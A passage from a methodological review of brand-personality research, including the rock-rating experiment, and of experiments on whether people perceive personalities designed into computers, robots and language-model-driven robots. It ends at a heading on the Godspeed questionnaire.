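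The confusion between brand and category is easier to see if we divide the target effect of brand $j$ into two parts:

$$t_j = c_{g(j)} + b_j$$

Here $c_{g(j)}$ is the effect of the brand's product category and $b_j$ is what the brand itself adds. Suppose that off-road vehicles average 1.5 points more on ruggedness than the average brand, and that one make scores 1.6 points more. The make has a large target effect, but only 0.1 points of it distinguish the make from the average off-road vehicle. Aaker's brands ranged from soup to sports cars, so much of the variation between them could have come from their categories. As evidence, Avis and colleagues cite *Do brands lack personality?* (Romaniuk and Ehrenberg, 2012), which found that consumers tended to attribute the same traits to brands in the same category.

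Aaker can reply that consumers do find the vehicle rugged, whatever the reason, and that she lists the product category among the sources of a brand's personality. This answers the charge that the rating is false, but it does not help a marketing manager who wants to know how her vehicle differs from its rivals. She could limit the comparison to other off-road vehicles, though Austin and colleagues warn against using the scale this way.

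Kumar suggests that researchers explain traits to respondents in person when the words have shifting meanings. "Western", for instance, is meant to suggest a bold and adventurous way of life, but an Indian respondent might take it to mean "foreign". Explaining the traits would probably make the answers more comparable. It would also give respondents more hints about what the researcher hopes to hear, which is a problem if the questionnaire already influences the answers too much.

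### Forced ratings and free choice

Aaker asked consumers to think of each brand as a person and warned them that the request might sound unusual. Avis and colleagues see a contradiction in this method, because neither step should be necessary if consumers already see human traits in brands. They think that the instruction, together with the questions that follow, can produce the perceptions it is meant to reveal.

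Avis and colleagues describe several ways a scale could create the personality it reports. Respondents often defer to researchers and try to give the answers they think the researchers want. A question about whether soup is "confident" implies that soup could be confident, and leading questions can change what people remember. In an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, people watched a film and then answered a question that mentioned an object that wasn't in it, and some later believed they had seen the object. Aaker's respondents also had to rate every trait. They could choose 1 for "not at all descriptive", but that is different from having no opinion, and people who are unsure tend to choose the midpoint. Avis and colleagues observe that the average ratings in Aaker's study were close to the midpoint.

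If people only have to mark the traits that they think apply, they mark very few. Romaniuk and Ehrenberg gave consumers a list of descriptions that included 13 of Aaker's traits and did not ask them to imagine the brand as a person. Avis and colleagues report that users of a brand ticked only 9% of the traits for it, and non-users ticked 5%. At those rates, a user would tick about four of Aaker's 42 traits and a non-user about two. Respondents ticked the other kinds of description more often, so laziness probably does not fully explain the low rates.

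These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that consumers have a full personality profile of every brand they buy, but they are compatible with consumers having a few definite associations. If everyone ticked "rugged" for Marlboro and nothing else on a list of 42 traits, the rate would be only about 2%, even though everyone shared the association. People may also leave a box empty when their opinion is weak, for example if they would have rated Marlboro 3 out of 5 for "confident". Forced ratings record both weak and invented opinions, while free choice leaves out some of both.

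Open questions turn up even fewer traits. *Time to retire the concept of brand personality?* (Oklevik, Supphellen and Maehle, 2019) collected free associations to six brands and found that personality traits were "practically non-existent". It recommends giving up the concept and studying the human associations people do have, such as a brand's representatives and typical users. For example, someone might associate Nespresso with George Clooney without thinking of the coffee as charming.

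For her master's thesis, *Testing the concept of Brand Personality in Spontaneous Associations*, Almeida (2021) analysed answers from 119 people who gave three words for each of 15 brands, including Nike, Ikea and Coca-Cola. One group wrote down whatever came to mind first, while the other group's question contained the word "personality". Personality words were rare in the first group's answers and more common in the second's. Almeida coded all of the roughly 4,000 words herself, which leaves some room for error, though she classified each word without regard to which question had prompted it.

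Unsurprisingly, people mention personality more when the question does. Someone asked to describe a colleague in three words might say "tall", "accountant" and "Leeds", and still have a firm opinion about his honesty. A question about honesty would then retrieve that opinion rather than create it. Almeida's comparison therefore shows that the wording affects what people report, but not whether they remember their answers or make them up. The stability of Aaker's ratings over two months doesn't settle this either, because a person could make up the same answer twice from the same advertisement. The free associations do suggest that a brand's personality seldom comes to mind unprompted, so it may have little influence on someone choosing soup in a hurry.

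A milder view is that the instruction to imagine a brand as a person helps people express what they already think. Davies and colleagues question whether asking if brand X would be trustworthy if it came to life as a human being measures anything different from asking whether respondents agree that brand X is trustworthy. They propose that researchers ask people both questions and compare the answers.

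The instruction comes from brand personification, and Avis and Aitken (2015) conclude in *Intertwined* that this technique began as a research "gimmick". Avis and colleagues trace it to James Vicary, a market researcher who also carried out a fraudulent study of subliminal advertising. Vicary's other work is no evidence about whether people answer this kind of question truthfully, though the history may explain why the method has so little theory behind it. The comparison with other imagination exercises is a stronger objection. Market researchers have also asked people to think of brands as animals, and Avis and colleagues mention a participant who associated KFC with a zebra. They suggest that, by the same logic, someone could build a scale to measure how zebra-like brands are.

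### The rock experiment

Avis and colleagues applied Aaker's method to photographs of three rocks, which they called G, H and I, to test whether it could produce a personality where none existed. Rocks have no advertising, typical users or chief executive, so none of Aaker's usual sources of personality could explain the ratings. Because all three objects were rocks, differences between product categories could not affect the results either. They chose rocks that looked different from one another.

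The participants were 225 non-marketing students at a New Zealand university, who received chocolate for taking part. A researcher read them an adapted version of Aaker's instruction, which asked them to think of each rock "as if it were a person". They then rated each rock from 1 to 5 on all 42 of Aaker's traits while its photograph stayed on the screen. The order of the rocks varied between participants. Only four of the 230 people who started withdrew, including a geology student who could not think of rocks as people.

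Avis and colleagues regard their instruction as weaker than Aaker's because they left out her examples of brands with human traits. But they also added a sentence telling students who could not see how a word applied to look at the picture again and think of the rock as a person. This may have put more pressure on the students to find an answer, and it directed their attention to the rock's appearance.

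By the usual standards the scale worked well. The alphas for the five dimensions ranged from .77 to .89. The three rocks differed significantly on all five dimensions and on 41 of the 42 traits, all except "secure". Rocks G and I averaged 4.10 and 3.71 for "confident", higher than the 3.33 that Aaker reported for brands.

| Dimension | Rock G: mean (standard deviation) | Rock H: mean (standard deviation) | Rock I: mean (standard deviation) | Estimated share of variance between rocks |
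|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | 2.44 (0.86) | 3.36 (0.73) | 2.90 (0.83) | 24% |
| Excitement | 3.61 (0.78) | 2.61 (0.87) | 3.36 (0.83) | 28% |
| Competence | 3.47 (0.86) | 2.92 (0.82) | 3.10 (0.85) | 10% |
| Sophistication | 3.59 (0.90) | 2.20 (0.93) | 3.20 (1.07) | 35% |
| Ruggedness | 2.83 (1.00) | 3.38 (1.13) | 2.74 (1.16) | 9% |

The differences are large as well as statistically significant. A common measure of size is the difference between two means divided by the typical standard deviation. For the sincerity of rocks H and G, this is

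$$d = \frac{3.36 - 2.44}{\sqrt{(0.73^2 + 0.86^2)/2}} \approx \frac{0.92}{0.80} = 1.15$$

Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen student's score for rock H would be higher than another student's score for rock G about four times in five.

The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of target variance, calculated from the means and standard deviations. For sincerity, the variance of the three means is about 0.21 and the average variance within a rock is about 0.65, so differences between the rocks account for 0.21 / 0.86, or 24%, of the total. This is close to the 27% for attractiveness and assertiveness in the laboratory groups of people who rated one another. The students' agreement about which rock was more sincere would be respectable in a study of people, although the comparison favors the rocks, since there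 were only three and the researchers chose them to be distinctive.

In a follow-up, another 20 students rated the same rocks and then explained what they had been thinking. For each rock, at least 15 of the 20 described it as if it were a person. Four students pictured rock G as a business person or a city dweller, and others called it "devious" or "a back-stabber". Students tended to see rock H as a modest, reliable countryman, often a farmer, although one saw "a hardened boss". They agreed less about rock I. One student pictured a hippy living off the land, and another pictured someone feminine, bubbly and trendy.

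Some of the students' mental pictures of G did not predict their ratings. One student who imagined G as a rich New York businessman gave it 5 for "corporate", while another who also imagined someone in business gave it 1. The first student gave G 3 for "outdoorsy", perhaps because they had no idea and chose the midpoint. Many of the descriptions of G were also unflattering, and students could not express traits such as back-stabbing on a scale without negative words.

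### What the rocks establish

The experiment won the 2016 Ig Nobel Prize for economics, an award for research that is funny and thought-provoking. In *Does Our Brand Like Yoga?*, Tanusondjaja says it raises the question of whether brand personality tests report anything meaningful. Avis and colleagues argue that the method created the rocks' personalities and can therefore create personalities for brands too.

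Part of this argument is convincing. Nobody thinks a rock is honest, but the ratings had acceptable alphas and gave each rock a distinct profile, so those two results cannot show that a target has the traits being rated. This goes further than the work of Arias and colleagues with invented adjectives, which showed only that meaningless words can produce a high alpha. The students understood the words and still rated things to which most of them do not apply.

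A method that produces ratings where people have no prior opinions may still record prior opinions where they exist. People can describe the character of a stranger in a photograph, but that is no reason to think they invent their opinions of their friends. Likewise, the ratings of rocks don't show that consumers invent the personalities of brands. To tell whether the ratings of Campbell's soup record prior opinions, we would need evidence that we don't have for the rocks, for example that people made the association before the survey or that it affects what they buy.

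The experiment also had no control group of students who rated the rocks without the personification instruction. Avis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much the instruction contributed, compared with the forced ratings, the leading questions and the students' wish to please. If a control group had given similar answers, the questionnaire or the rocks would explain most of the result.

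The rocks' different appearances could explain their different ratings. Avis and colleagues write that if the method had not created the personalities, the ratings should have been random or mostly at the bottom of the scale. But several of Aaker's words apply to rocks literally. The average rating for "smooth" was 3.98 for G, 2.08 for H and 2.35 for I, probably at least partly because of their surfaces. "Tough" fits almost any rock, and its ratings for G (3.38) and H (3.22) were close.

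Students may then have used metaphor to get from a rock's physical features to a personality. One student described G as "A big New York type businessman, rich, smooth". A smooth rock can easily suggest a smooth talker, and then someone who is successful and not quite honest. A rough stone might similarly suggest a farmer, and farmers have a reputation for being down to earth. Only three to six students mentioned physical features when explaining their rating of a given rock, but people are not always aware of what prompted an impression.

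If this explanation is right, the students' ratings contained information about the rocks, but not about their sincerity. The trustworthy-sounding voices in Lavan and Sutherland's study are a close parallel. Packaging could affect brand ratings similarly. A plain brown wrapper may make a chocolate bar seem honest, and a company that wanted this effect would find the ratings useful even if consumers had never thought about the bar's honesty before.

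### Ratings of strangers

Psychologists faced a similar problem decades earlier with ratings of people. In 1966 Frank Passini and Warren Norman asked students who had been together for less than 15 minutes, with no chance to talk, to rate one another's personalities. Their ratings produced the same five factors as ratings by people who knew one another well. The factors could hardly have come from knowledge of how the strangers behaved.

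A likely source of these dimensions is people's beliefs about which traits go together. If I assume that talkative people are also adventurous, and a stranger's loud shirt makes me think he is talkative, I will rate him high on both. Many raters with the same assumptions would produce an extraversion factor even if all their guesses about individuals were wrong. The same could happen with brands and rocks, which would explain why ratings on the words in a dimension correlate when raters know almost nothing about the target.

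Passini and Norman's result does not show that the five factors exist only in raters' minds, because people may have learned from experience that talkative people tend to be adventurous. Nor does it show that the strangers' guesses were wrong. In 1988 Linda Albright, David Kenny and Thomas Malloy reported three studies in which 259 people rated others they had never spoken to. The raters agreed significantly about extraversion and conscientiousness, but not about the other three dimensions. Their ratings on both traits also correlated with what the targets said about themselves. Agreement about extraversion seemed to depend largely on how attractive the target was, so the raters were judging by appearance, and were partly right.

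The same factors appear in self-reports and in ratings by others, which McCrae and Costa, two of the main proponents of the Big Five, consider one of the strongest arguments for the model. Passini and Norman's study of strangers weakens this argument if it rests on the factors alone, because self-reports and ratings by others could both reflect the same beliefs about words. But McCrae and Costa also point out that researchers had shown agreement between observers as early as the 1960s. Shared beliefs about words cannot explain why several observers who know a woman rate her as more conscientious than her brother, so the observers must also be responding to some difference between the two.

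Researchers could check a person's personality ratings against other evidence about that person. They have no comparable evidence for a rating of a rock's sincerity.

### Brand personality as a theory of perception

Davies and colleagues accept much of this criticism but keep the concept. They cite the rocks as a reason to ask whether "personality" is the right name for what the scales measure, and would prefer to say that the scales use personified questions to measure intangible associations. They also reject the Big Five as a model for brands, partly because it is a classification derived from ratings and does not explain why anyone would judge a brand by those five traits.

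Davies and colleagues instead draw on two theories. According to the stereotype content model, from social psychology, people judge strangers by warmth and competence, and often infer competence from status. Signalling theory, from economics, concerns situations in which one side knows more than the other. Consumers can't inspect a company's honesty, for example, so the company pays for advertising and other signals that suggest it is honest. Davies and colleagues conclude that sincerity, competence and status should matter for all brands, while other dimensions may matter only in particular markets or cultures.

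Davies and colleagues first looked for these dimensions in 21 existing scales, using two coders who compared the words in each dimension and ignored the labels. The scales contained 16 different dimensions. Sincerity appeared in 19 of the scales and competence in 16, which fits the theory. Excitement appeared in 20, which fits it less well, and the coders could identify status in only three. Davies and colleagues suggest that excitement and sophistication may be facets of status. They also acknowledge that many researchers had started from earlier lists of words, so some of the similarity between the scales comes from those lists.

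Davies and colleagues next reanalysed two data sets, one with 4,626 customers' and employees' ratings of 15 corporate brands and the other with 3,607 ratings of the United States, Canada and Japan. In a new survey, 113 people rated their own employers. Sincerity, competence and status emerged each time and explained 56% to 72% of the variance. But the researchers had set the analysis to find three dimensions, seeded each with a word such as "warm" or "prestigious", and discarded the words that did not fit, so the three dimensions were quite likely to appear. Even so, no coherent competence dimension emerged for the countries until the researchers replaced "competent" with "efficient".

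The predictions are better evidence. For the corporate brands, each dimension independently helped predict satisfaction, with competence helping most and status least. For the countries, all three helped predict whether people intended to visit the country or buy its products. Status did not help predict how satisfied or engaged people were with their employers, but it did help predict how well the employer matched their self-image.

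One argument against the Big Five is also a problem for the new theory. Davies and colleagues argue against basing brand personality on human personality by citing a brain-imaging study by Yoon and others, which found that people process judgements about brands and humans in different parts of the brain. But if people think about brands differently from how they think about people, it is less obvious why they should judge brands by warmth and competence. Perhaps they apply the same standards through different mental processes, but the imaging result is at best neutral between the two theories.

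The rock ratings fit the new theory surprisingly well. Students gave rock H higher marks than rock G for "friendly" (3.28 against 2.28) and "honest" (3.48 against 2.45), and lower marks for "successful" (2.74 against 3.82) and "upper class" (2.02 against 3.75). The two rocks resemble familiar stereotypes, the poor but honest farmer and the rich but untrustworthy businessman, which differ in the ways the stereotype content model emphasises. The students may have judged the rocks by the standards they apply to strangers, starting from what little they could see. Consumers who know a brand only from its packaging and price may judge it in a similar way. Their impressions could still affect what they buy. Someone who sees a bank as a shady businessman has a reason to keep her money elsewhere, but a researcher would have to check whether she does.

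## Robot experiments: whether observers see the personality that designers built in

An experimenter can control how a robot behaves. She can program one robot to talk a lot and another to say little, show them to different people, and see whether the talkative one gets higher ratings for extraversion. Researchers have less control over brands, because they can't decide everything that shoppers see. They couldn't check the students' ratings of rocks this way either, because the rocks did nothing and nobody had designed them to have particular traits.

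The experimenter can therefore divide the target effect of robot $j$ into a part that she chose and a part that she didn't:

$$t_j = \beta x_j + u_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the robot's setting, for example 1 for the extraverted version and 0 for the introverted one, and $\beta$ is how much that setting changes the rating. $u_j$ covers everything else about the robot that affects its ratings, such as its shape, voice or job. A manipulation check tests whether $\beta$ differs from zero. Researchers usually treat it as a preliminary to studying whether people like or trust the robot, but here it matters more than those later questions.

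### Dominant and submissive computers

The first experiments of this kind used ordinary computers. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) looked for the smallest set of cues that would make a machine seem to have a personality. They recruited 48 people whom a standard test had classed as dominant or submissive, and each worked through a problem with a computer. The dominant computer made assertions, gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one asked questions, made suggestions, expressed low confidence and always went second. The researchers wrote all the responses in advance and gave both computers the same information, so only the style differed.

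People rated the dominant computer as more dominant, with an $F$ statistic of 15.92 on 1 and 44 degrees of freedom. This can be converted into a share of variance, leaving aside the variance due to the participants' own type and to whether it matched the computer's:

$$\frac{F}{F + 44} = \frac{15.92}{59.92} \approx .27$$

This matches the target's share for assertiveness in the laboratory groups of people, though the researchers had written the two scripts to be opposites.

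The scripts had no significant effect on ratings of warmth or competence, and by the same calculation each effect was only about 3%. So people did not simply prefer one computer and rate it higher on everything. But 48 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Ratings of competence did depend on the rater. Dominant people found the dominant computer more competent, submissive people found the submissive one more competent, and this match between person and machine accounted for about 21% of the variance. On average, the two computers were rated about equally competent because the scripts affected the two groups' ratings in opposite directions. Testing only for a target effect would therefore have missed most of the scripts' influence on perceived competence.

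In *Adaptive Agents and Personality Change* (Moon and Nass, 1996), 88 participants worked with a computer for two rounds. In some conditions, the computer's personality switched between rounds from dominant to submissive or the reverse. Participants gave an average usefulness rating of 7.20 to a computer that became like them, 5.98 to one that was like them throughout, and 5.88 to one that became unlike them. Most of the other ratings followed the same pattern.

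The result suggests that people respond to a change in a machine's manner much as they respond to a change in a person's. It also shows that the machine's personality consisted of little more than its wording, since the researchers reversed it by changing only the sentences. Few of us would say a colleague had a dominant personality if all trace of it vanished between two rounds of a task.

### A robot dog and a shopping robot

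In 2006 Kwan Min Lee, Wei Peng, Seung-A Jin and Chang Yan studied the question with a physical robot, Sony's robot dog AIBO. In a two-by-two design with 48 participants, introverts and extraverts each met either an introverted or an extraverted AIBO. The two versions differed in verbal and non-verbal behaviour, and participants recognised the personality the researchers had intended.

Preferences for the AIBO were the opposite of those in the computer studies. Introverts and extraverts each enjoyed the AIBO with the opposite personality more, according to Zhang, Kovacs and colleagues in *Exploring Robot Personality Traits and Their Influence on User Affect and Experience*. Walters, Syrdal and colleagues report in *Avoiding the Uncanny Valley* that Yan and others described the same pattern in 2004, and that people also found the AIBO of the opposite type more attractive and more intelligent.

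Later work has not settled whether people prefer a robot like themselves. Walters and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Tapus and Matarić in which people responded better to a robot whose designed personality matched their own, and another from the same year in which people generally preferred the chattier robot. With 48 participants, a two-by-two design has only about 12 people in each combination, so either of the early results could be partly due to chance. The task might also matter. Someone solving a problem with a computer may want it to work the way they do, while someone playing with a robot dog may enjoy a personality unlike their own.

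Results on recognition have been much more consistent than results on preference, and people also recognize a robot's personality outside the laboratory. Ludewig, Döring and Bley (2013) gave a commercial shopping robot an extraverted manner and tested it with 194 people in a home improvement store. The shoppers found it more extraverted and more socially acceptable than the conventional version. Shoppers have other things to think about than a robot's character, so this result is stronger evidence that the cues are easy to read than another laboratory result would be.

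### Appearance

A large $\beta$ doesn't make $u_j$ small. Walters and colleagues showed 79 students, nearly all of them men, three videos, each showing a different robot that hears the doorbell and fetches a man listening to loud music. All three robots were built on the same commercial base. The mechanical-looking one flashed a single light, beeped and lifted a gripper. The "basic" one had two lights, a poor synthetic voice and an arm that pointed. The humanoid one had lights for eyes and a mouth, a recorded human voice and an arm that waved.

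The students rated each robot from 1 to 5 on one question per trait. The average extraversion rating was 2.35 for the mechanical robot, 3.08 for the basic one and 3.72 for the humanoid. The humanoid robot also scored highest on the other four traits, though its lead over the mechanical robot ranged from 1.17 points for agreeableness down to 0.35 for emotional stability.

Walters and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to a halo effect, in which liking one feature of something raises ratings of its other features. Students who liked a robot's appearance did rate its personality more highly, and most of the traits were flattering. But a halo effect alone would probably have raised all five traits by similar amounts, whereas extraversion rose almost four times as much as emotional stability. A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that a robot that talks and waves really does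 behave more sociably than one that beeps. The same explanation could apply to agreeableness, which students rated by judging how interested in people the robot was.

The study can't separate the effects of looks and behaviour, because each body came with its own voice, lights and gestures. Walters and colleagues accept this and argue that a robot's features make sense only as a whole. They also left out a "not applicable" option to encourage the students to decide, so some answers may be as forced as those about the rocks.

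A study of remote-controlled robots separates the machine's appearance from the personality behind it more clearly, because the personality belonged to a human operator and stayed the same with or without the robot. In *Personality Perception of Robot Avatar Teleoperators in Solo and Dyadic Tasks* (2017), people carried out three communication tasks, sometimes in person and sometimes through a robot they operated, and online judges rated their personalities from video. The judges' ratings were internally consistent either way. But the robot affected how much the judges agreed with one another, and when the operators were talking to someone else, it also shifted the ratings towards traits that its appearance suggested.

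### The task

In the avatar study, the task strongly affected which traits lost or gained agreement. *What you do is who you are* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2013) also connects a robot's perceived personality with the context of its task. Even if its manner stays the same, a quiet robot might seem discreet when it guards a building and unfriendly when it greets guests.

Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Tay and others that fits this idea. People accepted a healthcare robot more readily if it was extraverted, and a security robot more readily if it was introverted. But these results concern acceptance, and people may have seen the extraversion equally clearly in both jobs. In *Keep an Eye on the Task!*, Kuchenbrandt, Häring and colleagues had 73 people take instructions from a "male" or "female" robot on a stereotypically male or female task. The type of task affected how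 many errors people made. This shows that a task can change an encounter with a robot, but not that it changes the traits people see in the robot.

### The rater

Walters and colleagues also tested whether students' own characteristics predicted their ratings. Extraverted students gave the mechanical and basic robots higher personality ratings than introverted students, after allowing for how much they liked the robots' appearance. The standardised coefficients were .24 and .32, meaning that a student one standard deviation more extraverted gave ratings about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation higher. Students who knew more about programming gave the mechanical robot lower ratings (−.37). Neither characteristic predicted ratings of the humanoid robot. Perhaps a human voice and a wave gave students enough information to judge personality, while a beep left them to imagine more of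 it.

In an earlier study, Woods and others in the same group found that people did not tend to project their own traits onto a robot. The 28 participants met a human-sized, mechanical-looking robot in a simulated living room. They rated their own traits as stronger than the robot's, and the ratings varied with gender, age and technological background. Some of the participants' traits did correlate with traits they saw in the robot, but with so few people and several traits on each side, a few such correlations could easily arise by chance.

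People's responses may also depend on what they believe they are interacting with. Shechtman and Horowitz had people type messages to a computer that gave scripted replies, but told some of them that they were talking to a person in the next room. They present the experiment as a challenge to the view that people treat computers much as they treat one another. Because the replies came from the same script, differences between the groups could be attributed to what the participants believed. Nass and colleagues had no such comparison, so their experiment could show that people perceive personality in a computer, but not that they respond to it exactly as they would to a person's.

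### Robots driven by language models

Until recently, designers had to write a robot's lines themselves. Now they can describe a personality to a language model and have it produce the dialogue, including replies to things nobody anticipated. Researchers then have to find out whether observers see the personality the designers described, and whether they also see traits the designers didn't describe.

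For *Robots with Attitudes*, Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) used Vicuna, an open language model from 2023, to create an agreeable and a non-agreeable art teacher. In a pre-test, 66 people each read one of two dialogues in which a chatbot guesses the word someone has in mind. The agreeable chatbot asked polite, relevant questions, while the other made snarky comments and showed little interest. Both guessed the word in the end. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the first chatbot's agreeableness at 5.00 on average and the second's at 2.38.

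Readers also rated the agreeable chatbot as more conscientious, more emotionally stable, more empathetic and more intelligent, although Becker and colleagues had tried to change only one trait. The difference in conscientiousness is partly justified, since a chatbot that makes little effort at the task is being less conscientious. The difference in intelligence looks more like a halo effect, although Becker and colleagues suggest that readers may have thought the uncooperative chatbot didn't understand the aim of the game. It is hard to be sure because all the readers in a group saw the same dialogue. Any peculiarity of that dialogue is part of $u_j$, and adding more readers would not have averaged it out.

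In the main experiment, 63 people played a drawing game with a humanoid robot that used the same two personalities. Players had 30 seconds to sketch an object while the robot commented and tried to guess it. They again recognised the difference in agreeableness, and the agreeable robot again seemed more emotionally stable, but this time there was no measurable difference in conscientiousness. The task may explain this. A separate image-recognition program supplied the guesses for both personalities, so the rude robot guessed as diligently as the polite one, and players scored about the same with each (6.39 and 6.60 drawings out of 12).

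In this experiment, the robots' gestures and facial expressions conveyed personality along with the language model's words. The agreeable robot gave a thumbs-up and looked happy after a correct guess, while the other put its hand to its face and looked angry after a wrong one. The pre-test is therefore better evidence that people can recognise the personality from the model's words.

Becker and colleagues also found that players who saw more agreeableness in the robot scored higher, and suggest that an agreeable robot may improve some people's performance. But the robot's assigned personality made no significant difference to the score. It seems at least as likely that scoring well led players to see the robot as more agreeable, because they liked it better when it recognised their drawings.

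Zhang and colleagues (2025) first measured what personality people see in a robot before anyone has tried to give it one. Fifty people watched a 15-second video in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, gave its name and said that it greeted guests at restaurants. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated it .76 for conscientiousness and .23 for neuroticism, with the other traits in between. These ratings reflect what people expect of robots more than what they observed in NAO, which had barely spoken.

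The researchers then had GPT-4o write a backstory for each of three versions of the robot: a baseline that followed these expectations, one with high extraversion and one with high neuroticism. The model used the backstory and a note on speaking style to generate the robot's replies, and a human operator approved each one. Sixty-six people did three well-being exercises with one of the robots and then rated its personality. They recognised both intended changes, but they also found the neurotic robot less conscientious than the baseline.

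The last column of the table below gives each difference in standard deviations, calculated from the published means, so that results on the two studies' scales can be compared.

| Experiment | Trait | Intended? | Average ratings | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, written dialogue | Agreeableness | Yes | 5.00 against 2.38 | 2.2 |
| | Emotional stability | No | 5.39 against 3.33 | 1.4 |
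| | Conscientiousness | No | 5.50 against 4.33 | 0.9 |
| Becker and colleagues, robot | Agreeableness | Yes | 4.70 against 2.70 | 1.5 |
| | Emotional stability | No | 5.33 against 3.45 | 1.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025), extraverted robot against baseline | Extraversion | Yes | .71 against .56 | 0.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025), neurotic robot against baseline | Neuroticism | Yes | .40 against .24 | 0.9 |
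| | Conscientiousness | No | .72 against .88 | −0.9 |

In two of the four comparisons, an unintended change was about as large as the intended one. Someone who saw only the neurotic robot's ratings could not have told whether its designers meant to make it anxious or careless.

Zhang and colleagues point out that neurotic people also tend to be less conscientious, so the ratings may follow a pattern that exists in people. Raters might assume that an anxious robot is disorganised, just as people rating strangers assumed that certain traits go together. Or the language model, which learned from text by and about people, might actually have written less organised replies. The instructions may also have contributed, since the note for neuroticism included the instruction to "struggle to speak fluently". Researchers could separate these explanations by having someone count the signs of carelessness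 in the transcripts without judging the robot's personality.

The neurotic robot also came across as less neurotic than it was instructed to be. Zhang and colleagues had divided the scale into thirds and asked for a score in the highest, but .40 falls in the middle third. The exercises may have made the robot seem less neurotic, because one of them involves naming three good things. In a sample reply, the robot says that it is "um, grateful" for its colleagues' support, which sounds hesitant but hardly distressed. The instruction and the perceived trait were thus related, but a designer couldn't infer one from the other.

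### Reading a cue and having a trait

The manipulation checks are evidence against one criticism of the brand scales, that ratings come only from the questionnaire or from the rater's wish to please. If that were true here, the dominant and submissive computers would have received the same scores, and they did not. In most of these experiments each person met only one version, so they could not have guessed the hypothesis by comparing two. The ratings therefore partly reflect how the machine behaved, even though the scales have other problems.

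A successful check shows that observers recognise the scripted trait, not that the machine has the trait beyond its script. The dominant computer was dominant only during one exchange, in sentences that the researchers had written for it. If a participant had changed the subject, the computer would have had no dominant reply to give. An audience can likewise recognise cowardice in a convincing performance by an actor who is not a coward.

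Robots driven by language models come somewhat closer to having a tendency than robots with a fixed list of sentences do, because their instructions shape replies that no one wrote in advance. But the experiments tested this for about half an hour at most, in a single setting and with the instructions in place. They weren't designed to find out how the robot would behave in a different situation, or what would remain if someone deleted the instructions.

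The check can also be rather circular. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a table of behaviours that psychologists associate with each of the Big Five traits, such as starting conversations with strangers, and then gave participants a Big Five questionnaire. If the model follows the table and the participants pay attention, a robot described as extraverted should get higher extraversion ratings. This tests whether the model can express a description in dialogue, but we would expect the ratings to match the description whether or not the robot had any personality of its own.

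In *Customizing Robot Personality*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 79 people. Half set a robot's Big Five traits with sliders before planning a party with it, and the other half talked to a robot with every trait fixed at the middle setting. Both robots ran on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. People who had the sliders reported more change in the robot's personality (43 against 24), so they noticed that the settings had an effect, but this check did not measure which traits they thought had changed. People with the fixed robot also reported some change, even though its settings had stayed the same.

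Participants who could adjust the robot's personality rated it less authentic than those who could not, with an average of 4.09 out of 7 compared with 5.40. One said that it "felt odd deciding how the robot would interact with me". People may stop seeing a personality as the robot's own once they have chosen it, or the chosen personalities may have been less convincing than the middle setting the other group had, since nearly everyone with the sliders moved them. A third group could settle this by talking to robots with settings that earlier participants had chosen, without knowing that anyone had chosen them.

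## What robot scales measure, and the view that personality lies between robot and observer

Many of these experiments measured a robot's personality with a questionnaire written for people. Researchers usually change only the subject of each statement, so that "I am talkative" becomes "the robot is talkative". *Personality Measurement and Design in Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) reviews 35 studies, some of which measured the robot's personality and some the user's. Of these studies, 31% used the Big Five and another 26% used extraversion alone.

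A questionnaire written for people may contain the wrong questions for a robot. *Towards a Personality AI for Robots* (2022) calls the Big Five the most common model for assessing robots, but a problematic one, because there is little reason to assume that a model of human differences fits machines. The model may fit androids built to be as humanlike as possible, but a model for all robots would also have to cover Mars rovers and theme-park animatronics. The dimensions may also change when people rate robots instead of humans. When researchers adapted the HEXACO, a human questionnaire with six dimensions, to measure the traits that Italians perceive in robots, they ended up with four.

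### Scales of general impression

The best-known robot questionnaires, the Godspeed questionnaires, measure how users perceive a robot and do not claim to measure personality. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) introduced them in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots* for engineers with no training in experimental psychology. Raters choose a point from 1 to 5 between two opposite words. The pairs form five scales: anthropomorphism (for example machinelike/humanlike), animacy (dead/alive), likeability (unfriendly/friendly), perceived intelligence (foolish/sensible) and perceived safety (anxious/relaxed).

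A few of the 24 pairs, such as irresponsible/responsible, could come from a personality questionnaire. Others describe the rater. "Dislike/like" measures her feelings about the robot, and the safety pairs measure her emotional state. If a robot scores high on everything, people find it lifelike, pleasant, clever and reassuring, but it could still be reserved or outgoing.

Researchers who use Godspeed to study personality can therefore miss it. Weiss and Bartneck (2015), in *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, describe an experiment with 45 people in which the robot NAO was introverted or extraverted and worked as a cleaner or a tour guide. The experimenters used only the intelligence scale and found no significant differences. This is weak evidence that people overlooked the robot's extraversion, since an intelligence scale was unlikely to show whether they had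 noticed it.

The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), which Carpinella and colleagues published in 2017, comes somewhat closer to measuring character. Raters score how closely they associate each of 18 words with robots, from 1 to 9. Six words measure warmth (such as "happy" and "compassionate"), six measure competence (such as "reliable" and "knowledgeable") and six measure discomfort (such as "scary" and "awkward"). Warmth and competence come from the stereotype content model, which Davies and colleagues applied to brands, while discomfort emerged from factor analysis. According to the HRI Scale Database, the scale measures the social attributes that people ascribe to machines. This is a narrow form of attributed personality, with no dimension for how outgoing or curious a robot seems.

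Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*, separate whether a machine seems to have a personality from what kind of personality it seems to have. Their questionnaire covers 19 aspects of people's experience with chatbots, robots and virtual characters. It includes items on whether the agent has a personality, but leaves the kind of personality to existing questionnaires, such as those for the Big Five. Someone may well agree that her voice assistant has a personality but have no opinion about how conscientious it is, and she would still have to choose a number on a Big Five questionnaire.

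### The dispute over Godspeed

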